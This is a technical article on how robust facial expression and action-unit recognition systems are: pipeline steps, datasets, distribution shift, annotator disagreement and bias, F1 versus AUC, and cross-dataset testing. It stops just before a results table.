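# How robust facial expression and action-unit recognition is to distribution shift and controlled interventions

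## What expression and action-unit recognition systems do, and what robustness means for them

Facial expression recognition is the automatic analysis of what a face shows in a photograph or video. An expression classifier assigns the face to one of a fixed set of categories, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral. An action-unit detector instead identifies individual facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, without naming an emotion. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, separates both tasks from attempts to infer what a person feels. Unlike an expression, pain or depression cannot be observed directly.

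Developers build both kinds of system by training a neural network on faces that people have labelled, and the network tends to work best on faces that resemble those. Robustness is the degree to which its output stays correct on faces that differ from the training faces, such as those of other people or those recorded with another camera or in a darker room. Researchers can test it by running the system on a dataset from another source, or by changing one property of a face and checking whether the output changes too. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

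### From a photograph to an output

A phone snapshot might show a woman laughing at a kitchen table, her head turned slightly and a bright window to her left.

The software first has to find the woman's face. A detector returns a rectangle around it, often with five landmarks marking the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Georgiou and colleagues report that the large web datasets usually use MTCNN, a cascade of three small networks. Newer single-pass detectors such as RetinaFace find more faces that are small, half covered or seen from the side. The detector may still miss her, perhaps because the window leaves half of her face in black shadow, or because a scar or a palsy makes her face unlike those in the detector's training data. The system then produces no output. Benchmark scores tend to leave out these misses, since web datasets often consist of faces that a detector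 had already found.

Alignment comes next. The software locates more landmarks, commonly 68, and computes the scaling $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that bring the landmarks $p_i$ in the photograph as close as possible to their positions $q_i$ on a standard face:

$$\min_{s,R,t}\ \sum_i \lVert q_i-(sRp_i+t)\rVert^2$$

This straightens a tilted head but cannot correct a turned one, because the woman's far cheek is foreshortened and rotation within the image plane cannot restore it. Some systems fit a three-dimensional face model for this reason. Landmarks can also be misplaced, especially on a face with one drooping mouth corner if the landmark model learned from symmetrical faces. Georgiou and colleagues warn that such errors carry over into recognition and that alignment is critical for action units. In a small crop, a faint smile may move a lip corner by only two or three pixels, and a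 misplaced landmark can shift it just as far.

Some pipelines then even out the lighting. Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values over the full range. Retinex methods treat the image as a product of reflectance and illumination, $I = R \cdot L$, and keep the reflectance. Without this step, the network can learn to treat lighting as part of the expression, since a shadow down the cheek may resemble the fold that a smile makes. It is not well established how much this step helps on new datasets. For newer, learned forms of light correction, Georgiou and colleagues found that studies rarely isolate the effect, so nobody has quantified it.

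The remaining crop has a fixed size, typically 112 or 224 pixels square, and the network turns it into a list of numbers called features. These features are not guaranteed to describe only the expression. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* that expression models often overfit to identity, so the features encode who the person is. Feature extraction is the main concern for an unusual face, because a heavy brow or deep lines around the mouth can push the output towards anger while the face is at rest.

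The last layer converts the features into scores. An expression classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each category and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An action-unit detector computes a separate probability for each action unit $a$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad q_a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_a}}$$

The classifier returns the category with the highest $p_k$, so it always picks one, even for a face that fits none of them. The detector declares unit $a$ present if $q_a$ exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, so it can report any number of units, including none. Small disturbances matter most when the scores are close to the point where the decision changes. Suppose the woman's scores are 2.0 for happiness and 1.8 for surprise, with everything else far lower. The probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45, and a shadow that adds 0.3 to the score for surprise is enough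 to change the label.

### Action units and what they leave open

Action units come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a numbered catalogue of visible facial movements by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. AU1 raises the inner ends of the eyebrows. AU6 lifts the cheeks and gathers the skin at the outer corners of the eyes, and AU12 pulls the lip corners up and back. AU24 presses the lips together, a small change that a moustache can hide and that can look like naturally thin lips. Trained coders note which units are present in each frame of a recording and, in some datasets, grade each one's strength.

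A classifier would probably label the laughing woman's face "happiness", and a detector would probably output AU6 and AU12. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, stress that FACS describes movements, not the affective state directly. Inferring emotion from action units takes a further rule. EMFACS treats AU6 together with AU12 as a sign of happiness, and EmotioNet, a large web dataset, labels a face with AU1, AU2, AU12 and AU25 (raised brows, a smile, parted lips) as "happily surprised". Such a rule can fail even when every action unit is right, since bright sun, for example, produces AU6 in people who are not enjoying themselves.

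The robustness of these outputs matters because people act on them, for example in pain assessment and driver monitoring. European legislators regulated the technology partly because of its weaknesses. *Recital 44* of the EU AI Act lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the key shortcomings of systems that infer emotions, and adds that expression varies across cultures, situations and even within one person. Recitals impose no duties, but the Act's articles restrict these systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education among the practices banned since February 2025, with exemptions for medical and safety uses, and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Deployers of permitted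 systems must also inform the people concerned under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, whose general start date was 2 August 2026 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The European Commission does not regard merely observing a smile as emotion recognition, so a detector that only reports AU12 would seem to fall outside these rules until somebody uses its output to infer happiness.

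### The datasets

Most expression datasets come from the web. Mollahosseini and colleagues entered 1,250 emotion-related keywords into three search engines. Twelve annotators then labelled 450,000 of the images for expression, valence (how positive or negative the face looks) and arousal (how excited or calm it looks). Turnbull and colleagues describe the origins of RAF-DB and FERPlus, and Georgiou and colleagues give the size of ExpW.

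Most action-unit datasets were recorded in rooms with a fixed camera. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, BP4D contains recordings of 41 young volunteers who heard a joke, an insult and a startling noise, smelled something foul, put a hand in ice water, watched a video, sang and played darts. *Macro- and Micro-Expressions Facial Datasets* reports that BP4D+ extends this to 140 people and adds thermal cameras and sensors for heart rate and breathing. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* describes the Sayette Group Formation Task (GFT), in which groups of three strangers simply talked. The UNBC-McMaster archive shows patients moving a painful shoulder.

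| Dataset | Source of the faces | Size | Labels | Recording conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | Google, Bing and Yahoo, keywords in six languages | about 1 million images, 450,000 labelled by hand | 8 expressions, valence, arousal | uncontrolled |
| RAF-DB | Flickr, English keywords | 29,672 images | 7 expressions, plus compound ones | uncontrolled |
| FER2013 | Google image search, 184 keywords | 35,887 images | 7 expressions | uncontrolled; greyscale, 48×48 pixels |
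| FERPlus | the FER2013 images | 35,887 images | 8 expressions, as votes of ten crowd workers | as FER2013 |
| ExpW | web images | 91,793 images | 7 expressions | uncontrolled |
| DISFA | adults watching a four-minute video | 27 people | 12 action units with intensity | laboratory, stereo camera |
| BP4D | volunteers aged 18–29, eight tasks | 41 people, 328 clips | 27 action units | laboratory, 2D and 3D |
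| BP4D+ | volunteers, ten tasks | 140 people | action units | laboratory, 2D, 3D, thermal, physiological |
| GFT | strangers in conversation | 96 people, 172,800 frames | 19 action units | unscripted talk in groups of three |
| UNBC | patients with shoulder pain | 25 people, 200 sequences | action units with intensity, pain ratings | arm-movement tests |

Action-unit datasets contain far fewer people than frames. GFT has 172,800 frames, but they come from 96 people, with 1,800 frames each. Neighbouring frames of one face are nearly identical, so the sample size for judging how well a detector works on new people is closer to 96 than to 172,800. The datasets also differ in which action units they label. DISFA's coders did not code AU24, so a detector trained only on DISFA has no output for it.

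### Three ways in which data can shift

An image $x$ and its label $y$ have a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which describes how often they occur together. A distribution shift is any difference in $p(x,y)$ between the data a developer trained a model on (the source dataset) and the data someone later applies it to (the target dataset). Since $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y|x)$, either factor can change, and it helps to treat changes in the base rates $p(y)$ separately.

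The most familiar kind of shift is a change in the images, $p(x)$. For example, a classifier may be trained on well-lit portraits and then used on laptop webcam images taken from below in dim rooms. An annotator would still label a smile as a smile, so in principle a model that had learned $p(y|x)$ perfectly would lose no accuracy, but real models have learned it only where they had plenty of training images.

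Base rates, $p(y)$, change when some expressions become rarer or more common. FER2013 contains 547 images of disgust, about 1.5 per cent of the total, whereas in a laboratory dataset where everyone poses each of seven expressions once, the share is one in seven. The effect on a detector follows from Bayes' rule. If faces with and without AU12 look the same as before, and only the share of faces showing it moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then the correct probability moves from $q$ to $q'$:

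$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose AU12, the lip-corner pull in a smile, was present in half of the training frames but is present in only a tenth of the new ones, while faces with and without it look the same as before. An ambiguous frame to which the detector correctly gave a probability of 0.6 should now get 0.14. If the detector keeps its old outputs and its old threshold of 0.5, it will report too many smiles.

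In the remaining case, people label the same face differently, so $p(y|x)$ changes. One team may code AU12 at the faintest trace of a smile, and another only when the smile is plain. FER2013 and FERPlus are close to a pure example, because FERPlus relabels the FER2013 photographs using ten crowd workers per image. A classifier that reproduces the FER2013 labels will lose accuracy on FERPlus wherever the two sets of labels disagree. Handling light or pose better would not reduce this loss, and it is debatable whether the loss is the model's error at all.

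The three kinds of shift often occur together in practice. Changing the labels usually changes the base rates too, which changes the right answer for ambiguous faces, as the AU12 example shows. Changes in the images can be measured without labels. Turnbull and colleagues compared image features from three datasets using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical distributions. The score was 0.90 for AffectNet and FERPlus and 0.94 for RAF-DB and FERPlus. But because it doesn't depend on labels, it would be 1 for FER2013 and FERPlus, whose labels differ.

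### Interventions

Suppose a classifier does well on AffectNet and poorly on FERPlus. FERPlus images are greyscale rather than colour, and smaller, at 48 pixels a side. Their labels come from crowd votes rather than single trained annotators, and they were collected with different search terms, which brought in different people. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the drop in performance, and the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed. Turnbull and colleagues see the mixture as useful because such shifts resemble deployment conditions more closely than artificial blur or noise does. This is a fair reason to measure the total drop, though that measurement does not identify the cause.

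An intervention is a deliberate change to one property of a face or image while everything else stays fixed. An image can be written as $x=g(s,u)$, where $s$ is the property to be changed, such as the direction of the light, and $u$ is everything else. The tester replaces $s$ with $s'$, keeps $u$, and compares the model's output $f(g(s,u))$ with $f(g(s',u))$. In the kitchen photograph, the tester would keep the woman and her laugh the same but move the window to her other side.

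Testing a classifier on the same picture of a face before and after darkening it isolates the effect of brightness. If existing pictures are instead sorted by brightness, the dark and bright groups may also differ in expression. In a dataset of film stills, for example, frightened faces may well appear in dark scenes more often than happy ones do. If a classifier then does worse on the dark pictures, the reason may be the darkness, or it may be that fear is hard to recognise in any light.

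The test also detects changes that don't show up in average accuracy. If darkening 1,000 face images turns 100 correct outputs into wrong ones and 100 wrong outputs into correct ones, accuracy is unchanged, even though lighting alone has changed 200 of the outputs. Counting these changes requires no labels, because it only compares the model's outputs before and after darkening.

A robust model's output should stay the same under changes that don't affect the expression, and it should change when the expression does. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that returned "neutral" for every face would be completely stable. If a tester raises the lip corners and changes nothing else, the probability of AU12 should go up and that of AU1 should not change.

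An intervention does not show how often the change occurs in real use, and a failure under light from directly below may matter little in an office with ceiling lamps. Interpreting the result also depends on everything else having stayed fixed. This is easy to defend when changing brightness but much harder when making a face look older, because aging deepens some of the same lines around the eyes and mouth as AU6 and AU12.

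## What a benchmark score measures: labels, test splits and thresholds

A benchmark score measures how often a model's output matches the labels that people gave a set of test faces. It depends on the model, but also on who labelled the faces, the mix of faces in the test set and, for an action-unit detector, the threshold. Changing the labellers, the mix of faces or the threshold can make one model overtake another even though neither model has changed.

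### Disagreement between annotators

Mollahosseini and colleagues tested their own labels by giving 36,000 AffectNet images to two annotators each. Neither annotator saw the other's answer or the search term that had found the image. They could choose one of eight expressions, "none" of these, "uncertain" or "not a face", and they chose the same category for 60.7 per cent of the images. Among the expressions, agreement was highest for happiness. When one annotator chose it, the other did too in 79.6 per cent of cases. When one chose fear, the other chose fear in 61.1 per cent of cases and surprise in 15.3 per cent. Agreement on "none" was 9.6 per cent, which lowers the overall figure.

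These 36,000 images became the AffectNet test set, which needed one label per image. Where the two annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the search term, if either did. This settled 29.5 per cent of the disagreements, and they chose between the two labels at random for the rest. About 28 per cent of the images therefore have a randomly chosen label, and a classifier that predicts the other annotator's label for one of them is marked wrong.

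It is tempting to read 60.7 per cent as the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, but the true ceiling is higher. Let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who would choose category $k$ for a given face. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. A classifier that always gives the most popular answer matches a random annotator with probability $\max_k p_k$, which is never smaller. If 70 per cent of annotators see fear in a face and 30 per cent see surprise, two of them agree 58 per cent of the time, while the classifier is right 70 per cent of the time. And since $\max_k p_k \le \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$, the average agreement $A$ limits the ceiling $C$ on both sides:

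$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \sqrt{A}$$

With $A = 0.607$, the best possible accuracy is between 61 and 78 per cent, assuming each test label comes from one randomly chosen annotator with the same eleven options. The ceiling is probably higher for most benchmarks, because they keep only the seven or eight named expressions and drop the "none" images that annotators found hardest to agree on.

In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues describe how they labelled the FERPlus dataset. They first stopped collecting labels for a face once two crowd workers agreed, but found the results unsatisfactory, so they collected ten votes for every image. On 10,000 of the images, they compared the majority label from smaller groups with the majority label from all ten workers. The two matched for 46 per cent of the images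 with three workers, about 67 per cent with five and more than 80 per cent with seven.

Ten votes show how much annotators disagree about a face, but the usual score ignores this. Barsoum and colleagues trained some of their networks on the full distribution of votes, which raised accuracy by a little over one percentage point compared with training on the majority vote alone, but they still measured accuracy against the majority vote. A face with four votes for fear, three for surprise and three for neutral therefore counts as fear, just like a face with ten votes for fear. A classifier that predicts surprise scores zero on the first face, although three of the ten annotators chose that label. If the classifier instead received credit equal to the share of votes for its answer, errors on contested faces would lower the score less than errors on clear ones.

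Better-qualified annotators may not remove the disagreement. In *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people with psychology degrees to rate computer-generated faces for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.19 across the 40 emotions. It was 0.58 for elation, 0.46 for anger and slightly below zero for interest. Schuhmann and colleagues call the average "moderate", which seems generous, and attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless raters. The same people agreed much more on some emotions than on others, which fits that explanation. However, 0.19 can't be used as an estimate of agreement on AffectNet, because the faces were synthetic and rating 40 fine-grained emotions is harder than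 rating seven coarse ones.

### Perceived expression and felt emotion

None of these annotators knew what the person in the picture felt. AffectNet's annotators saw only a photograph from the web. The search terms are a poor guide too, since of the images that Mollahosseini and colleagues found with words for fear, annotators labelled 4 per cent as fear and 28.6 per cent as happy. The label "afraid" in such a dataset means that an annotator thought the face looked afraid, and a classifier with perfect accuracy would have learned to predict that opinion.

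Researchers have long disputed how closely an annotator's opinion of a face matches what the person feels. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025), a review, notes that emotion scientists still disagree about whether emotions are innate responses, mental constructs, evaluations of a situation or self-organising states. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), scientists hoped that machine learning would settle whether each emotion has its own expression.

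The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues examined that hope in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They looked at machine-learning studies by researchers who hold that emotions are built into the brain and have universal expressions, and by researchers who hold that the brain constructs each emotion from context and past experience. According to a summary in InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers put in. The datasets above make this easy to see. If every annotator must choose from the same short list of emotions, a classifier trained on their answers will sort all faces into that list, and its accuracy cannot show whether the list was right. Barrett is not neutral, since she helped to found the second camp, but this argument holds whichever camp is right.

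InternetUA also reports, citing the article, that people in Western studies scowled in only 35 per cent of the cases in which they were angry. A flawless scowl detector, used to detect anger, would have missed the other 65 per cent. The 35 per cent figure does not measure how many scowls come from people who are not angry, which matters just as much to anyone acting on the output.

### Systematic annotator bias

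Random disagreement partly cancels out over many images. A bias that most annotators share does not, and a network can learn it. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for one kind: whether annotators call a woman "happy" more readily than a man who makes the same facial movements. They defined labels as unbiased if, once the action units are known, the person's gender carries no further information about the label:

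$$P(\text{happy}\mid \text{AU6},\text{AU12},\text{man}) = P(\text{happy}\mid \text{AU6},\text{AU12},\text{woman})$$

Chen and Joo tested whether annotators label the same facial movements differently in different groups of people. They ran OpenFace, a free action-unit detector, on five datasets and compared faces in which it found both AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (pulled lip corners), which together form a broad smile. In RAF-DB, annotators had labelled 80.8 per cent of these men and 90.5 per cent of these women as happy. The figures were 80.1 and 87.0 per cent in ExpW, and 77.8 and 86.0 per cent in the hand-labelled part of AffectNet. Two laboratory datasets with posed expressions, KDEF and the Chicago Face Database, showed no significant difference. In the web datasets, men were more likely than women to be labelled angry. Younger people were labelled happy more often than older people.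 Chen and Joo found no systematic difference between ethnic groups, but most faces in these datasets are white, which makes such a difference hard to detect.

The result depends on OpenFace being a fair measure for both genders. Chen and Joo compared it with expert coding of 24,600 images and found it equally accurate for men and women, at about 86 per cent for AU6 and 89 per cent for AU12. They concluded that any remaining gap must come from the annotators, but a gap could also arise if women smile more often in web photographs. Suppose half of the women but only 35 per cent of the men are smiling, and a detector finds 85 per cent of smiles and wrongly marks 10 per cent of unsmiling faces as smiling, for both genders. Then 89 per cent of the women it marks as smiling really are, compared with 82 per cent of the men. Even completely fair annotators would therefore produce a seven-point gap,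 about the size of the gaps in the web datasets. The laboratory datasets would still show no gap under this explanation, because men and women posed the same expressions there.

Chen and Joo also trained a network on ExpW and tested it on Chicago photographs in which 36.3 per cent of both men and women were happy. It labelled 39.2 per cent of the women and 33.4 per cent of the men as happy. They then changed labels in ExpW until its gap between the genders disappeared and trained a new network, which labelled 36.6 per cent of the women and 36.0 per cent of the men as happy. So a network does carry such a gap over to new photographs. But they also balanced the numbers of men and women with each combination of action units in the second network's training data, so the improvement may not come from the labels alone. Some bias in the labels is still likely, because psychologists have found that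 observers rate women's faces as happier than men's at the same smile intensity, but its size in these datasets is uncertain.

If the test set has the same bias, a classifier that leans towards "happy" for women will match more of the labels than one that treats everybody alike, and researchers who compare only accuracy will pick the biased classifier.

### Base rates, F1 and AUC

Action-unit papers mostly report F1, a score built from three counts. True positives ($tp$) are frames in which the detector correctly reports the action unit, false positives ($fp$) are false alarms and false negatives ($fn$) are misses. *Infant AFAR*, which evaluates an action-unit detector for babies, gives the formula as

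$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

Suppose the action unit is present in a share $\pi$ of $N$ frames. The detector catches a share $t$ of those frames and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of the others. Then $tp=\pi tN$, $fn=\pi(1-t)N$ and $fp=(1-\pi)fN$. Putting these in and cancelling $N$ gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi t}{\pi t+\pi+(1-\pi)f}$$

The base rate $\pi$ stays in the formula, so the same detector can get very different scores on two datasets. AU10 raises the upper lip. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, report that it is present in 64.8 per cent of coded frames in BP4D+ and in 1.1 per cent in UNBC, the dataset of patients with shoulder pain. For a detector with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.1$ on both, 1,000 frames would come out roughly like this:

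| | BP4D+ | UNBC |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with AU10 | 648 | 11 |
| Found | 518 | 9 |
| Missed | 130 | 2 |
| False alarms | 35 | 99 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The detector is no worse at telling faces with AU10 from faces without it, but UNBC has so many frames without AU10 that, at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, false alarms outnumber the few real cases.

AUC avoids this. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random frame with the action unit than to a random frame without it. Each comparison uses one frame of each kind, so AUC doesn't depend on how common each kind is, and the detector above has the same AUC on both datasets.

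In *Facing Imbalanced Data*, Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre (2013) tested the effect of skewed base rates using simulated classifiers and three large action-unit databases. Skew lowered accuracy, F1, two measures of chance-corrected agreement and the area under the precision-recall curve, in many cases dramatically. Only AUC was unaffected. They also warned that AUC can mask poor performance, as in the UNBC column. If the detector there gives only yes-or-no answers, it has a respectable AUC of $(1+t-f)/2=0.85$, even though 99 of its 108 reports of AU10 are wrong. The F1 of 0.15 would be more informative to a clinic acting on those reports.

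Jeni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each score both as obtained and after evening out the base rates. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* instead cites their paper to justify reporting only AUC in its main text, and leaves F1 to an appendix.

Expression classifiers have the same problem. Mollahosseini and colleagues trained one network on AffectNet's uneven mix of expressions and another with heavier penalties for errors on rare ones. On the original test set, which has more than 11,000 happy faces and only about 1,000 contemptuous ones, the first network was more accurate, at 72 per cent against 64. When they drew 200 test sets with equal numbers of each expression, the second was more accurate, at 63 per cent against 54. The first network's AUC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.80. That seems to contradict Jeni and colleagues, but AUC is robust to changes in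 base rates only when the mix of faces within each group stays the same. For fear, for example, the "not afraid" group includes seven other expressions, and balancing the test set replaces many easy happy faces with surprised ones.

Hinduja, Nourivandi and colleagues (2024), in *Time to retire F1-binary score for action unit detection*, argue that class imbalance makes the F1 described above unreliable and that researchers should instead use F1-micro, which adds up the counts over several classes before computing one score. This probably doesn't solve the problem. If the classes are "present" and "absent", every error counts once as a false alarm and once as a miss, so F1-micro equals accuracy. A detector that never reported AU10 would then score 0.989 on UNBC. If the classes are the action units, the common ones dominate the total.

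An F1 score is easier to interpret when compared with that of a detector that reports the action unit in every frame. Such a detector has true-positive and false-positive rates of 1 ($t=f=1$), so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of frames that contain the action unit. In BP4D+ this is 0.79 for AU10 and averages 0.41 over the twelve action units that researchers usually test, so a published average of 0.65 is only 0.24 higher than this detector's. Base rates can also make the harder of two action units look easier to detect. A ResNet50 network trained by Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues had an average F1 of 0.82 for AU14, the dimpler, and 0.21 for AU24, the pressed lips. Its AUC was 0.81 for AU14 and 0.87 for AU24, so it ranked frames better for AU24, but AU24 is present in only 3.9 per cent of frames.

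Part of that low F1 may come from the threshold, which was 0.5 for every action unit. F1 can also be written as twice the true positives divided by the sum of the frames reported and the frames in which the unit is present. Suppose the detector reports one more frame, and the unit is present in it with probability $q$. The denominator grows by 1 and the numerator by $2q$ on average. Reporting the frame therefore raises F1 whenever

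$$q>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

If a detector has an F1 of 0.21 and its probabilities are correct, reporting a frame raises F1 when the frame's probability exceeds about 0.11. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports none of the frames with probabilities between 0.11 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold might raise its F1 considerably but would not change its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

### Which people are in the test part

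AffectNet is large enough to set aside thousands of test faces. Action-unit datasets have too few people for that, so researchers use subject-exclusive cross-validation. They divide the people into, say, three groups called folds, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. The published score is normally the average of the test scores. Nobody appears in both the training and test data in the same round, but researchers still have to choose which people go into each fold.

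In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues measured how much this decision matters. They divided the 140 people in BP4D+ into three folds at random, and did so four times. For each division they trained three kinds of network (ResNet50, MobileViT and VGG16) with the same settings and a threshold of 0.5. They then took the standard deviation of each action unit's F1 over the folds and multiplied it by 1.96, which gives the usual 95 per cent margin. For ResNet50 the margin averaged ±0.065 over the twelve action units, but it differed widely between them:

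| Action unit | Base rate, lowest to highest fold | Mean F1 | F1 margin | Mean AUC | AUC margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU24, lips pressed | 0.026–0.055 | 0.21 | ±0.156 | 0.87 | ±0.068 |
| AU4, brows lowered | 0.028–0.087 | 0.33 | ±0.116 | 0.81 | ±0.058 |
| AU1, inner brows raised | 0.065–0.122 | 0.45 | ±0.111 | 0.83 | ±0.038 |
| AU14, dimpler | 0.565–0.645 | 0.82 | ±0.037 | 0.81 | ±0.033 |
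| AU6, cheeks raised | 0.453–0.540 | 0.86 | ±0.021 | 0.94 | ±0.011 |
| AU10, upper lip raised | 0.615–0.686 | 0.90 | ±0.020 | 0.94 | ±0.023 |

F1 varies most across folds for the rare action units, and much of this is because F1 depends on how common a unit is. AU24 is about twice as common in some folds as in others. A detector with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.1$ would get an F1 of 0.29 in the fold with the fewest AU24 cases and 0.45 in the fold with the most. AUC was steadier than F1 for ten of the twelve action units, with an average margin of ±0.034. The choice of network had little effect on how much the scores varied.

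Hinduja and colleagues then compared their margin of 0.065 with published results. They list 17 systems from 2021 to 2026 with average F1 scores on BP4D+ between 0.627 and 0.668. That range of 0.041 is smaller than the margin, and most new records beat the previous one by only 0.005 to 0.026. They conclude that much of the ranking cannot be distinguished from chance differences in how the data were split. They accept that the rise from about 0.55 for early networks to about 0.65 today is real progress.

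The margin, however, describes the F1 of one action unit in one fold, while the published scores are averages over twelve action units and all the folds. Averages vary less. How much less depends on whether the action units go up and down together. If they do so perfectly, a twelve-unit average on a single fold has the full margin of ±0.065. If they vary independently, its standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_a\sigma_a^2}\approx 0.012$$

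and its margin is about ±0.023. Averaging over three folds divides both figures by roughly $\sqrt3$, which gives something between ±0.013 and ±0.038 for a score of the kind people publish.

This range estimates how far the score would move with 140 new people. Reshuffling the same 140 into different folds should move it less, because each person is still tested exactly once. If the detector stayed fixed and the score were a simple average over people, reshuffling would change nothing. The score still moves somewhat because F1 is not a simple average and because researchers train a new network for each fold. With five folds instead of three, the paper's margin for a single fold rose from ±0.065 to ±0.099, as expected with fewer people in each fold. But the full five-fold score covers the same 140 people as the three-fold score, and dividing ±0.099 by $\sqrt5$ gives ±0.044, close to the ±0.038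 for three folds.

Comparing two methods is a separate matter again. If both are tested on the same folds, a fold full of difficult people lowers both scores, and much of the luck cancels out. With standard deviation $\sigma$ for each method and correlation $\rho$ between them, the difference has the standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For methods tested on unrelated folds, $\rho=0$, and the margin for the difference between their scores is between ±0.019 and ±0.053, wider than for a single score. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the margin shrinks to between ±0.006 and ±0.017. A gain of 0.02 on identical folds could then be real, while the same gain on different folds could easily be due to chance. Hinduja and colleagues do not report $\rho$. They found that the same action units were unstable for all three networks, which suggests shared errors. But the ranking of the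 networks could change with the split, so testing methods on the same folds does not remove all of the chance variation from the comparison.

The list does not show whether the 17 published systems used the same folds, so it is hard to know which case applies to them. Some of the scores may come from the older BP4D, which has 41 people, not 140. With about 14 people per fold, chance would affect those scores more, though BP4D's rare action units are less rare. The listed systems' average rose steadily, from 0.638 for 2021 to 0.656 for 2024. Real progress would produce such a rise, but so would researchers mainly publishing the runs that happened to beat the last record, so the trend does little to settle the question.

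So the experiment supports a weaker conclusion than its headline figure implies. A gain of 0.005 is below every margin calculated here. A gain of 0.02 may or may not be real, and papers usually leave out the information needed to tell. Hinduja and colleagues ask researchers to repeat the split and report confidence intervals, and to test on datasets held out of training entirely. It would also help to publish a score for each test person, because anyone could then compare two methods on the same people and calculate the margin for the difference without guessing at $\rho$.

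Expression benchmarks avoid the reshuffling because their test images are fixed, but chance still affects the scores. AffectNet's validation set has 4,000 images, 500 of each expression. If the images are independent, an accuracy of 63 per cent has a sampling margin of about ±1.5 percentage points. Training adds more variation. Barsoum and colleagues trained each of their networks five times on the same images and got a different accuracy each time. Scores for single expressions can be far less certain. Their percentages for contempt are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the FERPlus test set apparently had only 24 contemptuous faces. Their best network recognised one of them, and recognising a second would have doubled its score from 4.2 to 8.3 per cent.

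## Expression classifiers tested on datasets they were not trained on

Nearly all published scores for expression classifiers come from test images from the same dataset as the training images. Georgiou and colleagues compiled 185 scores of recent facial-expression systems, and 184 came from such same-dataset tests. Researchers who test a classifier on a different dataset usually find that it does much worse than one trained on that dataset. It is harder to establish how much of the difference is due to the classifier.

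### The protocol

In a cross-dataset test, a researcher trains a classifier on a source dataset, then tests it unchanged on held-out images from that dataset and on a target dataset. Doing this for every pair of datasets produces a matrix of scores with a row for each source and a column for each target. The diagonal holds the usual within-dataset scores.

Before a classifier trained on one dataset can be tested on another, the two datasets need the same expression categories. Turnbull and colleagues removed contempt because AffectNet includes it and RAF-DB does not. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) tested 24 datasets against each other in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, counting "grumpy" and "annoyed" as anger and "amusement" as happiness.

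The way researchers handle categories that one dataset lacks can move a score by several points. Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues (2026), in *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition*, used two sets of videos in which actors speak fixed sentences. RAVDESS has eight categories, while CREMA-D has six and lacks "calm" and "surprise". Classifiers trained on RAVDESS scored 59.8 per cent on CREMA-D after the researchers discarded every clip labelled calm or surprised by the classifiers. But the classifiers had labelled almost 30 per cent of the frightened clips as surprised, so many of the discarded answers were errors. Frightened clips make up about a sixth of CREMA-D, and counting only the errors on those clips would lower the score to about 57 per cent. When the researchers kept the "calm" answers and treated them as neutral, the score was 54.9 per cent.

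Classifiers trained on CREMA-D scored 75.6 per cent on RAVDESS, while those trained on RAVDESS itself scored 72.9. Eing and colleagues call this surprising, but the two scores are not comparable because the RAVDESS classifiers had to choose among eight categories, including calm and neutral, which look almost the same, and the CREMA-D classifiers had only six.

### Three networks on three web datasets

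Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, retrained three networks whose developers had each reported record scores. POSTER++ combines the image with facial landmarks, DAN uses several attention modules that look at different parts of the face, and DMUE tries to account for ambiguous labels. They trained each network on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW in turn, with seven categories, and obtained these accuracies in per cent:

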